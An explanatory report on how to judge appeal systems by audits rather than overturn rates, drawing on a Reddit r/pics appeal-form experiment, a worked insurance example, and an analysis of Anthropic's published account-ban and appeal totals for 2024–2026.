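The best test of a harder appeals process took place on r/pics, a Reddit photo forum with more than 29 million members. Volunteer moderators can ban people permanently, and a banned user could appeal with a single sentence. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the moderators to build a bot that replied to each appeal with a link to a form. The form asked people to explain what they had done and why, say what they would do differently, describe the rule in their own words, and pick out which of five comments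 the forum should allow. Moderators saw the appeal only if the person finished the form, which typically took about five minutes.

From April to August 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 880 people who appealed to either the ordinary process or the bot.

| | Ordinary process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
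| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, and they answered a larger share of the remaining appeals. The form also spared them most of the abuse. Software classed 57 of the first messages in the AppealMod group as toxic, and only five of the people who sent them finished the form, compared with about a third of everyone else.

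Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mostly deterred insincere and abusive people, since the number of granted appeals hardly changed. The experiment was too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate, calculated from the table, runs from a drop of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Because 11% of people succeeded under the ordinary process, the form could have prevented up to half of the successful appeals.

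As a second piece of evidence, the researchers trained a program on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict, from a person's first message, whether moderators would grant the appeal. When the predicted chance was ten percentage points higher, the odds of finishing the form were 40% higher. But the program learned which messages moderators had rewarded, and moderators said they favoured people who apologised, so someone furious about a mistaken ban would have scored badly. This preference also makes a granted appeal weak evidence that the ban was wrong, because many successful users may have admitted breaking the rule and received a second chance.

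The study collected no demographic information, so it can't show whether the English-language form put off people who speak English as a second language. In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 people who finished the form said they did not know the reason for their ban. The main experiment ended before ChatGPT existed. Someone with a chatbot could now answer the questions in seconds, so the form would probably deter fewer insincere users, while people without a chatbot would still have to answer the questions themselves.

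The last row of the table shows why judging a system by its overturn rate can be misleading. The form was assigned at random, so the bans in the two groups should have been equally sound. Yet the success rate almost tripled, because most people gave up before a moderator saw their appeal.

### Checking a correction

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests a quarter, 13% of them wrongly, and overturns only wrong denials on appeal. It updates its model and at the same time replaces a one-page appeal form with a five-page one. The update doesn't change the share of denials that are wrong, but the longer form halves the number of appeals.

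| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 600 | 300 |
| Overturned denials | 400 | 200 |
| Overturn rate | 67% | 67% |
| Wrong denials found by random audit | 13% | 13% |
| Wrong denials never corrected | 900 | 1,100 |

The insurer made 1,300 wrong denials in each quarter, and 200 more patients went without a correction in the second quarter than in the first. The overturn rate shows neither fact, and the insurer could still announce that overturned denials had fallen by half.

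An insurer can check whether a correction worked by auditing a random sample of cases from before the change and another from after it. Reviewers should not know which sample a case came from, or they may judge the new model more leniently. With 270 cases in each sample, the margin of error on the difference in error rates is almost 6 percentage points, so the insurer would probably notice if the error rate had halved but could easily miss a small improvement. With 1,100 in each, the margin is just under 3 points.

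The insurer should also report the audit results separately for people who did not appeal, since a model trained on appeals may improve mainly for the kinds of people who file them. It should report the overall error rate alongside this figure, because the error rate among unappealed denials can rise even when the model has not got worse. If reviewers had caught every wrong denial that someone appealed, the longer form would have raised that rate from 900 in 9,400 (9.6%) to 1,100 in 9,700 (11.3%) because fewer wrongly denied people appealed.

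Another check is to run the old and new models on the same set of decided appeals that were kept out of training. The cases are fixed, so a longer form can't affect the comparison. The set should include appeals that people lost on the merits as well as ones they won. Otherwise, a model that approved everything would get a perfect score.

None of this would reveal wrongful approvals, which the insurer has to count in a separate audit of approved requests. Suppose it also approves 90,000 requests a quarter, 900 of them wrongly. It then relaxes its threshold and approves another 1,000, half of them rightly:

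| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,300 | 800 |
| Wrongful approvals | 900 | 1,400 |
| Total errors | 2,200 | 2,200 |

Appeals would probably fall, and an audit of denials would show the error rate dropping from 13% to 8.9%. But the insurer would only have exchanged wrongful denials for wrongful approvals. That may be worth doing if a wrongful denial harms a patient more than a wrongful approval costs, but the insurer should make that choice deliberately.

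Finally, the insurer should keep dated copies of its notices, forms and deadlines, and check that they stayed the same. It should also record how many people open the form without finishing it, and how many denials its staff reverse informally. If it needs a new form, it can introduce it for a random half of patients first, as r/pics did, and measure the form's effect on appeals separately from the new model's. It can't control patients' use of chatbots and appeal services, which may grow from one quarter to the next.

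### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic bans people it finds breaking its rules, lets them appeal, and publishes totals for each half-year. The figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), and the later rows come from its August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates. The last three columns are calculated from these figures.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Overturned per 10,000 bans |
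|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 37 |

(The totals do not separate rejected appeals from those still waiting, so the overturn rate here is a share of appeals filed.)

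In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold to 42,000. At the previous overturn rate, there would have been about 13,000. We can learn very little from these totals about how many bans were wrong, because nobody appealed 11 million of them. Even if every appeal received a correct ruling, anywhere from 0.4% to 97% of all bans could have been wrong.

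The simplest explanation is that Anthropic mistakenly banned a larger share of people. Belo's suspension was one mistake from this period, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from paying customers who linked their bans to third-party tools. These reports show that errors happened, but not that they became more common.

Anthropic may instead have begun banning people for different reasons. Until mid-2025 its page mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, but the January 2026 version added its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The overturn rate barely moved in the half-year when that wording first appeared, but the mix of bans could have changed later. If 150,000 of the 2026 appeals concerned the older kinds of ban and succeeded 3.3% of the time, a 15% success rate among the other 248,000 would produce the published total.

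An increase in fake accounts could explain many of the bans, but it less easily explains the reversals. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had identified more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts that were extracting Claude's capabilities, but that is only 0.2% of the bans. If most of the extra bans had been of automated accounts whose owners didn't bother to appeal, the appeal rate should have dropped sharply. It stayed near 3.5%, so either genuine users appealed more often or the people behind the fake accounts appealed too.

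The appeals process may also have changed. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for government identification. If users could resolve a suspicion by providing it, some reversals would reflect new facts rather than a mistake in judging the original evidence. Appellants may also have used AI to write better appeals, or Anthropic may have become more willing to restore customers' accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so bans can reduce its revenue.

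Delay is a weaker explanation for the jump. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than usual, so some of the 42,000 reversals may come from appeals filed in 2025. But delay could explain the whole jump only if about a third of all appeals filed that year had succeeded late.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Anthropic could separate them with data that its totals leave out:

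| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More bans were wrong | A random audit of bans from each half-year, by reviewers who don't know the date |
| The mix of bans changed | Bans, appeals and reversals for each rule, detection method and type of account |
| Reviewers became more lenient or more careful | A fixed set of 2025 appeals, decided again by the 2026 reviewers |
| People supplied new facts | A reason code for every reversal |
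| Different people appealed, or wrote better appeals | Dated notices and forms, the number of unfinished forms, and the overturn rate for paying and non-paying users |
| Anthropic cleared a backlog | The dates of each ban, appeal and ruling |

Anthropic also publishes reports under the Digital Services Act that cover complaints about certain features of Claude, but the latest one listed as of July 2026 stops at December 2025, before the jump.

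The audit should include accounts that Anthropic did not ban. If its older detectors missed a lot of misuse, stricter ones could have produced more wrongful bans but also stopped many more rule-breakers. An audit of bans alone would count the additional wrongful bans but miss that benefit.
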